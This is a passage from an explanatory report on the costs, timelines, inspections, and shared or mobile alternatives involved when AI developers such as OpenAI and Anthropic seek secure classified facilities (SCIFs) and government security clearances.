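A cleared company's insider threat programme might combine records from security, human resources and computer monitoring. AI developers may already do some of this to protect their models, but a cleared company also has to pass relevant information to the government.

The company must report adverse information, but not rumours, about any employee who is eligible for classified access, even if the employee has since left. It must also report attempts to draw information out of cleared staff and any sign that a foreign intelligence service is targeting them. A federal appeals court held in *Becker v. Philco* (1967) that companies may not be liable for defamation over reports the government requires.

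A cleared company must promptly report actual, probable or possible espionage in writing to the nearest FBI field office, with a copy to the overseeing agency. This duty covers every company location and isn't limited to classified information. A cleared AI developer that suspected a foreign service of trying to steal its model weights would therefore probably have to tell the FBI, even if the attack didn't involve the SCIF.

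Cleared defence contractors must also immediately report any cyber incident on an approved classified system and include a sample of the malicious software if they have isolated one. The Pentagon can ask for access to their equipment for a forensic investigation, but contractors have to grant it only for determining whether an intruder took information created by or for the Pentagon and, if so, what was taken. This rule probably would not cover an AI developer with no defence contract, though the developer's own agreement could contain a similar one.

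### Government inspections

A company inspects its own security programme at least once a year. According to the eCFR's *Procedures*, the senior management official must then certify in writing that the inspection took place and the company has corrected any problems. DCSA also regularly reviews the company's security. It usually gives notice but can arrive unannounced, and its staff may look in any area or container the company controls. These reviews cover the company's whole classified programme and are separate from the accrediting agency's checks on the SCIF.

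DCSA normally reviews sites every 12 months if they hold classified material or have a FOCI agreement, and every 18 months otherwise. It gives each company one of five ratings, from superior to unsatisfactory, and should return within 30 days of an unsatisfactory rating. If a company can't protect classified information adequately, DCSA can invalidate its facility clearance, which stops the company from receiving new classified material while it fixes the problem. If the company doesn't fix it, DCSA can revoke the clearance.

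The best recent evidence on how well this works is *Industrial Security*, an audit that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published in April 2026. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews and documented 815 security violations. It was also tracking 1,032 open vulnerabilities at the end of September 2025.

A company commits a violation when it breaks the rules in a way that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Contractors reported most of the violations themselves, and most were data spills. By the end of the year, DCSA had closed 576 of them, after an average of about 67 days.

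A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to reach classified information, and inspectors usually find it during a review. The most common were in written procedures (231), security training and briefings (204), decisions about who may have access (162) and reporting (137). Computer security came fifth, with 111. An AI developer's engineers might expect to do well on computer security, but they could still fail on paperwork they hadn't been trained to keep.

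These numbers almost certainly understate the problems. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared sites, so 4,634 reviews could cover little more than a third of them in a year. Officials told GAO that each year of delay led them to find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities. The count of violations also depends heavily on companies reporting themselves, so a company with no reported violations may be careful or may not have noticed its spills.

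GAO also held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff. In six groups, participants said that many insider threat programmes weren't working. One recalled asking a five-person company about its programme and being told, "Well, we look at each other and that's it". Staff in all 12 groups wanted more colleagues. DCSA told the Pentagon in 2023 that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30% of cleared companies properly, and by September 2025 the Pentagon had not adopted any of the funding options that DCSA proposed.

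GAO recommended that the Pentagon:

- give regional staff better tools for analysing risk;
- decide what to do about the shortage of inspectors, whether by accepting fewer reviews, sharing the work with the military departments or taking other steps;
- assess the centre that oversees many of the companies without classified material on site;
- involve users throughout the development of DCSA's new computer system, the last part of which is due in fiscal year 2028.

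The Pentagon agreed with all four. It was already considering longer intervals between reviews, particularly for companies that keep nothing classified on site, and DCSA planned 800 to 1,200 remote reviews of such companies in fiscal year 2026. A developer with a non-possessing clearance might therefore rarely see an inspector. If it opened a SCIF, it would join the companies that DCSA is supposed to review every year and that DCSA's regional staff most want to visit in person.

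## What a SCIF costs and how long it takes

Published prices for building a SCIF range from under $300 to $1,800 per square foot, and published timelines range from six months to four years. Room size explains much of the difference in price. The timelines differ mainly because they start and end at different points.

### Published prices and a government check

*Navigating the new era of SCIF construction*, an early 2025 article in the business-location trade magazine *Area Development*, gave a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. In May 2026 the advisory firm Plante Moran put larger SCIFs at around $500 and wrote that smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000. The most detailed prices are in *The top factors and applications that increase the price*, which the builder Adamo Security updated in 2024. Adamo recommends budgeting at least $900 per square foot for a SCIF of less than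 200 square feet, and has seen prices as high as $1,800. Converting existing office space costs $600 to $750 on average, and the price can fall below $300 for a SCIF of 8,000 square feet.

These figures come from companies that build SCIFs or advise on property and contracting, and from a magazine that serves the same market. None of these sources lists the projects behind its numbers. Adamo's low figures also predate the rush to upgrade older SCIFs, which Area Development expected to increase competition for labour and materials.

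*Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), from the US Army Corps of Engineers, gives a formula that provides a rough check. The formula starts with the cost of an ordinary office, then adds one charge for the special construction and another for the security staff who watch over the building work. In the guidance's example, a 43,400-square-foot headquarters has a base cost of $161 per square foot and contains a 7,500-square-foot SCIF without shielding. The SCIF adds $202 per square foot for construction and $227 for security staff, which brings its total cost to $590 per square foot. It takes up 17% of the building but adds 46% to the price, and more than half of that increase pays for the security staff.

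For a SCIF under 5,000 square feet where the technical threat is low or medium, each of the two charges equals the cost of the ordinary office, so the finished room costs three times as much as the office, or 3.8 times as much with shielding. The Corps priced an office the size of its example SCIF at $252 per square foot, which puts the SCIF at about $757 per square foot without shielding and $959 with it.

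Both results fall within the companies' range, but the comparison is rough. The guidance expired in 2014, and building prices have risen since. On the other hand, the formula is for a new military building, while an AI developer would more likely convert an office it already has.

*Buildout of SCIF* (2025), a notice from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, estimated $6 million to $8 million for work at the agency's Mount Weather site in Virginia. This newer government estimate is less useful because it also covers general office construction and a cooling unit, and the notice doesn't give a floor area.

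### Why small rooms cost more per square foot

Some costs hardly depend on the size of the room. Adamo lists project management, design, the alarm, the access control system and the soundproof main door with its special lock. If these came to $150,000, they would add $250 per square foot to a 600-square-foot SCIF but only $50 per square foot to a 3,000-square-foot one. A small room also has more wall for its floor area. A 20-by-30-foot room has 100 feet of wall around 600 square feet, while a 50-by-60-foot room has 220 feet around 3,000, less than half as much per square foot.

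For the same reasons, one larger room should cost less than several small ones. SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* adds that most accrediting officials prefer as few separately accredited spaces as possible, because fewer spaces are easier to build and monitor.

The table's cost estimates for the smaller room use $750 per square foot (the top of Adamo's average for conversions) to $1,000 (the top of Area Development's range). Those for the larger room use $500 (Plante Moran's figure for large SCIFs) to $750. The allowances for design and contingencies come from the Pentagon's guide to pricing military buildings, the *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026). The shielding row uses the Corps formula, in which shielding adds 80% of the cost of an ordinary office, or $202 per square foot in 2012 prices.

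| | 600 square feet | 3,000 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Price per square foot | $750 to $1,000 | $500 to $750 |
| Construction (area × price) | $450,000 to $600,000 | $1,500,000 to $2,250,000 |
| With planning and design (× 1.09) | $490,500 to $654,000 | $1,635,000 to $2,452,500 |
| With contingencies (× 1.05) | about $515,000 to $687,000 | about $1,717,000 to $2,575,000 |
| Shielding, if the site needs it (area × $202) | about $121,000 | about $606,000 |
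| Total with shielding | about $636,000 to $808,000 | about $2,323,000 to $3,181,000 |

The larger room has five times the space for roughly three and a half times the price. The example assumes that the building already has suitable power and air conditioning and no asbestos. It leaves out rent, furniture, safes, classified computers and the company's staff. It may also count some costs twice, since Adamo includes design in a project's fixed costs and the published prices may already allow for some shielding. When comparing quotes, it helps to check what each one covers. The Pentagon's unit costs, for example, exclude design, cybersecurity, and buying and installing alarms.

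Some expenses are avoidable. According to Adamo, building walls and doors to a sound rating of 50 where 45 would do can add more than 15% to the total cost. A room in the middle of a building is cheaper than one with outside walls and windows. Rushed schedules add charges for overtime and express orders.

Restrictions on who can do the work also raise prices, but companies sometimes overstate these restrictions. Plante Moran writes that everyone working on the building must be a US citizen, which is stricter than the 2010 standard.

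### Running costs

Neither Area Development nor Plante Moran gives a cost for running a SCIF, so a developer would have to estimate it from the security rules. Staff are probably the largest expense. They have to manage the room, keep its records, test the alarm, escort visitors, prepare for inspections and look after any classified computers. In a small SCIF, one person might do several of these jobs, but each still takes time.

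The cost of guards depends on how the company stores its material. One guard post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave. A developer that already has guards on site may not need more. A developer without guards could keep everything in safes, which allow a longer response time and so might let it use an outside company's guards. Keeping an indoctrinated employee on call every night would add to the cost.

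Classified computers need their own hardware, software and maintenance. Some commercial software licences require an internet check that an isolated computer can't make. Industry raised this problem at the programme's March 2026 advisory meeting, according to the National Archives transcript.

Contractors may also have to replace equipment that still works. The General Services Administration is making them phase out approved safes and vault doors that have black labels between October 2024 and October 2028. Companies told MITRE that this would cost industry hundreds of millions of dollars, and complained that the government had given no clear evidence that anyone had exploited the old equipment. A developer buying second-hand safes should check that the labels are not black.

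Future upgrades are the hardest cost to predict because the dispute over shielding is unresolved. Area Development warns that some upgrades will require stripping a SCIF back to the building's shell. The company would then pay for the work and for somewhere else to use its classified material in the meantime.

### Leased buildings

A company that rents its offices needs its landlord's cooperation. Stolley and colleagues advise contractors to check whether the lease requires the landlord's consent to alterations and how long that consent takes. They also recommend getting the landlord to approve in advance any upgrades that a government contract may require, and settling who maintains the SCIF. If the building can't accommodate a required upgrade, the tenant should be able to end the lease.

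The time left on the lease strongly affects the annual cost. A $600,000 SCIF costs $60,000 a year over ten years, but $200,000 a year if the company has to leave after three. A landlord with a building suitable for a SCIF can ask for a longer lease or higher rent.

The landlord may also require the tenant to restore the space when it leaves, and so pay to remove the special walls and doors. The government's standard lease waives this requirement for federal agencies, but a private tenant would have to negotiate its own waiver. The tenant could argue that the next one may want the SCIF, since Stolley and colleagues consider an accredited SCIF a valuable feature that attracts government contractors. That argument is weaker in a building where the other tenants do no classified work.

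### Who pays

Defence contractors can often pass these costs on to the government. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable expenses, including a reasonable share of overheads. Under a fixed-price contract, the company has to include the cost of the SCIF in its price and bears the loss if its estimate is too low. Stolley and colleagues advise contractors facing higher SCIF rents to build them into contract renewals, which suggests that a company may have to absorb an increase until then.

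The government can pay for delays too. Jeffrey Spinnanger of the Department of War told the March 2026 meeting that once a contract is in place, employees who are eligible for SCI but waiting to be indoctrinated can charge their time to the contract, even if they spend the day reading a newspaper.

A company that builds a SCIF before it has a contract is less certain to recover the cost. Plante Moran reports that some requests for proposals ask for a SCIF that is ready to use, so companies may invest millions before they know whether they have won. Those that lose have no contract to pay for the room. Sharing a SCIF can also leave the host with costs it can't recover. MITRE recommends letting large contractors recover the cost of the security staff they need when subcontractors use their SCIFs, which implies that they can't always do so now.

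An AI developer that builds a SCIF only to read warnings about its own network would have no contract to charge, so it would pay for everything itself unless its agreement with the sponsoring agency provided money. If it also did classified work for the government, it could probably charge those contracts for their share of the room, but not for the time its engineers spent defending the company. It would have to keep records separating the two uses.

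### What each time estimate measures

The table shows what each published estimate covers.

| Estimate | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 18 months | Plante Moran | Accreditation, without planning and construction |
| 12 to 18 months | Area Development; Stolley and colleagues | Accreditation, with no stated starting point |
| Several months to over a year | MITRE | Accreditation by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), as companies reported it |
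| 12 to 24 months or longer | Cushman & Wakefield | Planning, construction and accreditation |
| 24 to 36 months | Area Development | A forecast for accreditation under new rules |
| 48 months | Spinnanger, in the National Archives transcript | From a defined government requirement until a company can do SCI work |

The estimate of 12 to 18 months for accreditation is hard to reconcile with 12 to 24 months for the whole project, because it would leave very little time to plan and build. The most likely explanation is that accreditation overlaps with planning and construction. The accrediting official reviews the concept and design before construction starts, so a company that counts from its first submission will include some of the building work. Plante Moran counts design reviews as part of accreditation even though it excludes the planning and construction period. Adding the two estimates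 would therefore probably count some of the time twice.

Some of the delay comes after construction ends. One company told MITRE that its accreditation "stalled for months with no explanation" while cleared engineers waited to use a finished room. Another submitted the same documents that a different site had used, but its review took three times as long because the regional office wanted different evidence. DIA took over accreditation for the Pentagon from the military departments in early 2021, partly because contractors had complained that the departments were inconsistent. MITRE recommends lending DIA some of the departments' specialists until it clears the backlog. If NSA or the CIA accredited an AI developer's SCIF, the wait might be shorter or longer than it was for these companies.

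The estimate of 24 to 36 months is the weakest because it rests on an untested prediction. Area Development wrote that the usual 12 to 18 months "could double" under standards it expected in 2025, but those standards had still not arrived by mid-2026.

Spinnanger's 48 months is the time a company waits before it can perform SCI work, so it covers much more than the room. He blamed the practice of approving the facility first and its information systems afterwards, and called the result "not acceptable by any measure". He didn't break the figure down, but MITRE's findings make it plausible. Companies told MITRE that connecting to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret information, often takes two years. If connecting to an SCI network took as long, two years for the room and two for the network would add up to 48 months.

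### Which steps can overlap

Sources differ slightly on the order of the first steps. Slides from NAVFAC, the Navy's construction command (2022), put concept approval first, while SAME's *Concept to Clearance* (2026) puts it after the risk assessment, the start of the construction security plan and the first checklists. The two orders are compatible if concept approval is the first formal decision and the other steps prepare for it. Consistent with this, Adamo Security's *Which documents you need for your accreditation package and best practices* describes a concept submission that includes a risk review.

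In the Pentagon's system, concept approval also certifies that no existing SCIF can meet the need. An AI developer with a suitable government SCIF nearby might therefore fail at this first stage and have to borrow space instead.

The table sets out the sequence. The overlaps are partly inferred from what each step requires.

| Step | What must come first | What can happen at the same time | Reported duration |
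|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the company and its staff | A sponsor | Everything up to the first use of SCI | Often more than six months |
| Prepare the risk assessment and get concept approval | A sponsor | Clearances | Not stated |
| Design the room | Concept approval | Clearances | 4 to 24 weeks |
| Get local building permission | The accrediting official's approval of the design | Ordering doors and filters | Depends on the local authority |
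| Order special doors and power filters | The accrediting official's approval of the design | Building permission and early construction | Up to a year |
| Build the room | Building permission and an approved construction security plan | Clearances and paperwork for computers | Two years for FEMA's larger project |
| Pass the final inspection | A finished room | Paperwork for computers | Part of the 6 to 18 months for accreditation |
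| Install and connect classified computers | An accredited room | SCI indoctrination | Often two years for SIPRNet |

Adamo Security's *The 6-Step Process to Integrating the Correct High-Security Features That Guarantee Accreditation* gives the design time and the order of the two building approvals. Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF* gives the delivery time for doors and filters.

Ordering these parts early can save months, but a company that orders them before the official approves the design may end up with the wrong ones. Starting the clearances early is safer because they don't depend on the room's design. The company can also prepare its computer security plan during construction, although SAME notes that networks can't be approved until the room is accredited.

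Bringing in another agency later takes more time. Four companies told MITRE that approval for one programme to use another's SCIF took ten weeks on average, and the longest reported wait was a year. The sample is very small, but even ten weeks is too long for an urgent warning.

An AI developer can save the most by doing without classified computers at first. If its engineers only need to read paper reports and talk to intelligence officers, the room is useful as soon as it is accredited. The best guide to the timeline is then Cushman & Wakefield's figure of 12 to 24 months or longer, counted from when the developer has a sponsor and begins planning.

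## Shared, mobile and borrowed space, 2024 to 2026

A company that can't afford a SCIF, or can't wait for one, has to use somebody else's. According to MITRE, the Department of War has stated that it has enough SCIFs for its current needs, although MITRE did not check this. If the department is right, the existing rooms are in the wrong places or their owners won't let other people in. *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, a legislative proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a January 2024 survey of more than 800 businesses in which 44% called access to classified environments the greatest barrier to working with the government.

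A company that uses someone else's secure room still needs a facility clearance and cleared staff. The Pentagon's Enhanced Security Program, which covers conversations up to Secret, is a partial exception. However, MITRE notes that the programme excludes any company that holds a facility clearance or is applying for one, so an AI developer that relied on it for early conversations would apparently lose access when it applied for a clearance.

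### Government rooms and other companies' SCIFs

In the simplest arrangement, an agency invites the engineers to its own building, shows them the report and keeps it when they leave. A non-possessing clearance is enough for this.

The Pentagon runs reading rooms for companies that want to bid on classified contracts. MITRE lists rooms at Fort Meade in Maryland, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, at some Army contracting offices and at regional sites of the Defense Contract Management Agency. Each room serves particular solicitations and contracting offices, so a developer couldn't use one to read an unrelated threat report unless its sponsor arranged it. Small companies complained that travelling to these rooms was expensive and that permission to enter was hard to get.

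MITRE recommends opening more shared facilities, with terminals for SIPRNet and for JWICS, the equivalent network for Top Secret information and SCI. It also wants visitors to have temporary access to their own companies' resources while they write proposals. A security engineer would have a similar need, because she might read that an attacker had used a certain account and then have to drive back to the office to check its logs.

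A cleared contractor's SCIF may be closer, but the contractor has to agree. Subcontractors told MITRE they had waited months to get into a larger contractor's SCIF, even though their company and staff had the right clearances. Some delays occurred because hosts were short of space, some because hosts interpreted the security rules strictly, and others for business reasons. The government rarely requires these hosts to plan for sharing, so a subcontractor that is refused has no recourse. For an AI developer, the obvious hosts are cloud providers and defence companies that it already works with. Some may also be competitors, and the developer might not want them to notice its security team arriving at short notice.

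In MITRE's questionnaire, 67% of defence contractors reported having at least one co-use agreement in force for a SCIF. This is hard to reconcile with interviewees' statements that such agreements are uncommon, unless most companies have one or two and could use many more. The evidence on why agencies hesitate is clearer. Interviewees said officials fear that sharing will complicate accreditation or leave it unclear who is responsible for the room.

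One company described an extreme case. A customer with a special access programme offered it an accredited, shielded room in the same commercial building and was willing to put the protections in writing. DCSA refused, reportedly because its control over a single door was not enough for co-use. The company had to stop and build another SCIF there. This is only the company's account, and DCSA may have had reasons it didn't share.

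Even after an agency agrees to share a room, visitors may be unable to use its computers. MITRE found that contractors with the right clearances and need-to-know could enter a shared SCIF but still lack access to JWICS, because network approval doesn't carry over as room approval is supposed to. Borrowed space is therefore most dependable for conversations and paper documents.

MITRE wants the department to make co-use the default and to require any programme that proposes a new SCIF to explain why it can't use an existing one. It also proposes a register of accredited rooms showing roughly where they are and whether they have space. The register would be on JWICS, so a developer without access to that network would have to ask its sponsor to search it.

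### Renting a shared SCIF

Some companies, including Nooks, now rent out accredited space under the name "classified infrastructure as a service". The provider runs the building and its security, and may supply connections to SIPRNet and JWICS. Customers are companies that already have a facility clearance, and they can rent for short or long periods, according to MITRE.

Congress ordered a trial of this model in section 874 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. GovWin's *Small Business Sections in the FY 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes it as a pilot programme to make shared commercial facilities easier to use for small businesses, universities and "nontraditional defense contractors" working on Secret and Top Secret programmes. The House and Senate bills had each included a version, according to NDIA, a defence industry association that supported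 both.

In US procurement law, a nontraditional contractor is broadly a company that has gone at least a year without doing Pentagon work subject to the government's full cost accounting standards. Revenue doesn't matter, so a large AI developer could qualify.

The pilot is less certain to suit a developer's purpose. The Federation of American Scientists published draft text for the pilot before Congress acted, and the final law may differ. The draft's first aim was to give companies somewhere to work "under existing classified contracts". A developer that wanted to read about attacks on its own network might not have such a contract. The draft also put the Pentagon's cost at zero, on the grounds that a commercial market already existed, which implies that tenants would pay the rent.

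Congress had backed the idea in two earlier laws, for fiscal years 2018 and 2022, but the federation found little measurable progress under either. The new pilot was active by March 2026. At that month's advisory committee meeting, Isaiah Rivers, the industry spokesman, asked which agencies were taking part and what they had achieved. According to the National Archives transcript, Jeffrey Spinnanger of the Department of War replied that his office was meeting about every two weeks with military organisations that already had contracts for such services. He reported progress at "a couple" of locations but did not name the locations or the providers. He also said his office had not changed any policy, because no policy forbade the model.

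Allyson Renzella of DCSA said her agency had begun carrying out a plan to provide Secret-level systems at shared sites. The sites would store no data, and a single authorization would cover both existing networks and new cloud services. This could remove much of the delay caused by approving a room first and its computers afterwards. But the plan covers only Secret systems, so a tenant that needed to read SCI on a screen would still face the slower process.

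The Pentagon has also made it easier for its own programmes to pay for rented space. In May 2025, its contracting policy office started a pilot for buying "Anything-as-a-Service", and the defence technology news site DefenseScoop reports that classified space is among the first categories. An agency could perhaps use the pilot to pay for a developer's access to a classified room, much as it pays for software.

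Rivers told the March meeting that shared facilities reduce risk "tremendously" because a very small firm no longer has to protect classified material on its own premises. He is probably right that a specialist will run a SCIF better than a five-person company would, but a shared building concentrates many companies' secrets in one place, which makes it a more attractive target. The tenants would also come under DCSA's National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center, which oversees companies that use classified material only at other sites. DCSA staff in GAO's focus groups said the centre was short-staffed, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal management.

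Large defence companies told MITRE they would use rented space mainly as a stopgap if one of their own SCIFs closed temporarily, if they had a short burst of extra work, or if they needed a room in a new region. One interviewee reported that a provider had demanded a fee to reserve space for a bid, and wouldn't refund it if the company didn't win the contract. MITRE couldn't verify this but recommends banning the practice. It also worries that providers could be "picking winners" by giving scarce rooms to the highest bidder. A well-funded AI developer might benefit from such an auction, but it would probably have to pay for a room all year to be sure of having one during an intrusion.

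Renting also depends on agencies accepting one another's accreditations, which MITRE considers a precondition for the whole business model.

### Temporary and mobile SCIFs

Military units have long set up SCIFs for a single operation or exercise. A photograph in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* shows US Marines laying barbed wire around one at a South Korean air base in April 2023. A room set up for one mission is a poor fit for a company that expects occasional warnings over several years.

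On 3 September 2026, the Pentagon announced a version for industry, the Secure Space Network. The Department of War (2026) plans to design, build and deploy about 50 mobile SCIFs, with "related information systems", across the United States. They will go to military bases, to industry sites such as APEX Accelerators (centres that advise businesses on selling to government) and to "other mission-relevant locations". The department's Office of Industrial Base Growth leads the project in partnership with the Space Development Agency. The department also mentions fixed facilities for longer-term use and describes the first 50 units as the start of a production line that could make more.

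The department wants to help companies that can't win classified work without a SCIF but can't justify the expense of one until they have won the work. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, calls this a "Catch-22". A mobile unit could let such a company start work while it decides whether to build.

The announcement left several details open, including the delivery dates, the exact sites and how companies would book time. *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026), published the day after the launch, noted that it was also unclear whether companies would have to pay. Burkhart and colleagues, who advise contractors at the law firm Holland & Knight, stress that the network does not qualify anybody for access to classified information, but they think it could help firms with non-possessing clearances.

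For an AI developer, the "related information systems" may matter more than the units' mobility. If the units arrive with working connections to classified networks, their users will avoid the long wait for a SIPRNet connection. The number of units is a bigger problem. Fifty units would average one per state, and the department intends them for suppliers that develop and make things for the military. A developer that needed a room the same afternoon might find the nearest unit several hours away or already in use for missile work.

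### Secret-level terminals

Engineers can access some classified information without a special room. Under an NSA programme called Commercial Solutions for Classified, government bodies issue portable equipment, which users call "SIPR flyaway kits", that connects to SIPRNet from almost anywhere. The kits originally went to senior officials who couldn't get to a secure building, but contractors who work alongside government staff now have them too.

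According to the National Archives, Leonard Moss, an industry member of the advisory committee, told the March 2026 meeting that employees love the kits because they are quicker and much cheaper than a fixed SIPRNet connection. As a chief security officer, he was less happy because his staff could use the kits at home, where he had no oversight, but not in his company's own building. DCSA oversees the building and had not authorised the kits, which come from other parts of the government, so it regarded them as outside its responsibility.

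Spinnanger said this "defies logic". He described a contractor having to sit in his car with the windows up to hold a conversation he could lawfully have had face to face inside. Spinnanger has a kit himself and called it a "dumb terminal" that keeps no data after use. He knew of no policy against using one in a room already approved for Secret work, and promised to settle the matter before the committee met again.

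Moss had asked to put the kits in an unclassified space that his company controlled, but Spinnanger's answer was about rooms already approved for Secret work. The difference matters to a company with a non-possessing clearance, which has no such rooms. Moss's proposal is easy to defend, since a supervised office is surely safer than a kitchen with a smart speaker. But the government accepts the risk of home use for particular people, and might not want to accept it for every contractor's meeting room.

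The kits can't replace a SCIF because they carry information only up to Secret. Spinnanger explicitly excluded SCIFs from his argument because they come under stricter rules. An engineer at an AI developer could use a kit to read a government team's Secret report the same day, but not an intelligence warning in an SCI compartment.

### Comparing the options

The table assumes that the company and its engineers already have the necessary clearances. The entries on emergencies and distance are mostly inferred from how each option works. The last row gives the earlier estimates for a company with its own 600-square-foot SCIF.

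| Option | Highest level | Time to arrange | Cost to the company | Who controls it | In an emergency | Distance from the security team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government building | SCI | Short, if the agency wants the meeting and has a room | Travel and staff time | The agency | Good for briefing a few people | Possibly a flight away |
| Another company's SCIF | SCI | Ten weeks on average for co-use in MITRE's small sample, and up to a year; one-off visits can be faster | Whatever the host charges | The host and its agency | The host's own work comes first | Depends on the host |
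| Rented SCIF | SCI | No reliable figure | Rent, and perhaps a reservation fee | The provider and its agency | Good only if the company has reserved space | Depends on the provider's sites |
| Mobile SCIF | SCI | Not yet known | Undecided at launch | Presumably the Department of War | Limited by about 50 shared units | Depends on where the units go |
| Secret-level terminal | Secret | Short, once an agency agrees to issue one | Low | The agency that issued it | Very good, for a Secret report | None, if the rules allow it in the office |
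| The company's own SCIF | SCI | 12 to 24 months or longer | About $515,000 to $687,000 without shielding, plus running costs | The company, under its agency's rules | Very good, if indoctrinated staff are available | None |

A government building is likely to be the quickest place to deliver a first SCI warning, because the agency that holds the information also controls the room and needs nobody else's permission. It is less convenient if the engineers must return daily for a month. Renting a secure room is better for that, provided the company has a lease before the problem arises.

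A developer could also combine options. An agency might brief two or three engineers on the SCI in its own building, then write the technical instructions at the Secret level and send them to a terminal near the people doing the repairs. Most of the later work could then be done near the network, and only questions about the source of the warning would require another trip to the agency's building. This works only if the agency can separate the instructions from the source and someone decides where a contractor may turn on the terminal.

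## AI developers and classified work, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both recruit people to manage classified work, and Anthropic has told job applicants that it holds facility clearances. The public evidence doesn't establish whether either company has an accredited SCIF in its own offices. Much of it comes from job advertisements, which are better evidence of what a company was planning than of what it has finished.

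### Proposals from 2024

People proposed SCIFs for AI laboratories before the laboratories had much classified work. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that research staff at the leading laboratories work in SCIFs. He also proposed strict vetting, data centres cut off from outside networks and regular test attacks by the NSA.

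His aim was to keep the laboratories' own research from foreign governments, especially China's. A company can build a locked, soundproof room for that purpose without permission. It needs a sponsor and an accrediting official only if it will bring classified government information into the room.

A few days earlier, the research organisation RAND had published a scale of five security levels for protecting model weights. Each higher level is meant to withstand more capable attackers, up to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The scale measures how hard the weights are to steal, so a developer could in principle score well on it without any government clearance.

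### First clearances and contracts

Anthropic seems to have entered the classified system partly to test its own models. By December 2024 it was advertising for a facility security officer. *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, the job listing, linked the post to the company's work with government agencies on testing for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Some knowledge about building such weapons is classified, so officials could presumably discuss certain results only with cleared staff. This is a useful precedent for a developer that wants classified findings about its own defences, because testing a model for dangerous knowledge differs from selling the government a service.

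In mid-2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A government customer can sponsor a company for a clearance, but the awards alone don't show that any of the four could keep classified material on its premises.

OpenAI was hiring for classified work by September 2025, when it advertised for a *Head of Industrial Security*. Applicants needed long experience in the field, including running SCIFs or programmes at several sites. The duties included working with the government so that the company would learn of possible threats in time and could pass the information securely to the teams that needed it. A developer would need a very similar arrangement to receive a warning about an attack from an intelligence agency. The advertisement doesn't show that OpenAI has received any such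 warnings, and some of the information about threats could be unclassified.

### OpenAI's agreement and Anthropic's dispute

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Department of War use its models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Industrial Security Lead* (2026), a job advertisement posted on 5 February, shows that the company was already expanding its security team.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said that the models it provided would run only in the cloud and that it would control their safety systems. Cleared OpenAI engineers would help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop".

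None of this requires a SCIF at OpenAI's offices. The models can run in someone else's accredited data centre, and engineers who work alongside a customer can use the customer's rooms. An office SCIF may be more useful to researchers. If they need to see how a model behaved on a classified task, they have to do it somewhere accredited for that material, and regular trips from San Francisco to a government building would be inconvenient.

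On 2 March, OpenAI added that the Department of War's intelligence agencies, such as NSA, would not use its services under the agreement, and that serving them would require a new agreement. The limit applies to OpenAI's services, so it wouldn't stop NSA from warning the company about a foreign service. But OpenAI probably couldn't rely on this agreement alone to show that its security engineers need to read NSA's intelligence.

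Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down at the same time. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose because it objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to transfer its services to another provider.

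Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic over the designation in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld it in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

A supply-chain designation and a facility clearance are separate decisions, so losing the Pentagon's business wouldn't automatically end Anthropic's clearance. It could do so over time, because a company can keep its clearance only while it needs access to classified information. Work for the intelligence agencies would satisfy that requirement, and Anthropic's recruiters mention such work.

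### What the job advertisements show

The clearest statement about Anthropic is in its job posting *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, in which the company says its industrial security team "owns the company’s Facility Security Clearances" and handles both collateral and SCI contracts for defence and intelligence customers. The posting doesn't give the level of the clearances. The new employee would be the second person hired for the team since the programme began.

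Anthropic also advertised for a *Head of Public Sector Security* to build a programme that meets the contractor rules. The evidence for a SCIF is much weaker. A copy of the facility security officer advertisement shows that Anthropic wanted experience of managing SCIFs and offered $220,000 to $340,000. For a physical security job, it listed SCIF standards as one of several kinds of useful experience. A company might ask for either kind of experience because it has a SCIF, plans one or uses somebody else's.

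OpenAI has advertised jobs that involve building and accrediting facilities. *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* was for a job in San Francisco helping with construction, accreditation and fixed facility checklists. The programme covers several locations, including San Francisco and Washington. *Program Manager, Industrial Security* required experience of building and accrediting several facilities "from the ground up".

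OpenAI's job posting *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* contains the most explicit description of SCIF work. The manager would oversee the "establishment, accreditation, operation, modification, and inspection readiness" of SCIFs and the equivalent rooms for special access programmes. OpenAI therefore clearly expects to have such rooms, but the wording doesn't show whether it already has a working SCIF or is still planning one.

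OpenAI also seems to have many people to clear. Its *Personnel Security Specialist* would manage a "high-volume" queue of clearance checks, SCI indoctrinations and visit requests. Some of those requests would be for visits to other organisations' secure rooms, which a company needs to make even if it has its own.

The table sets out the position of the two companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
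| Facility clearance | Strongly implied by its cleared staff and its security posts | Stated in a job advertisement, without the level |
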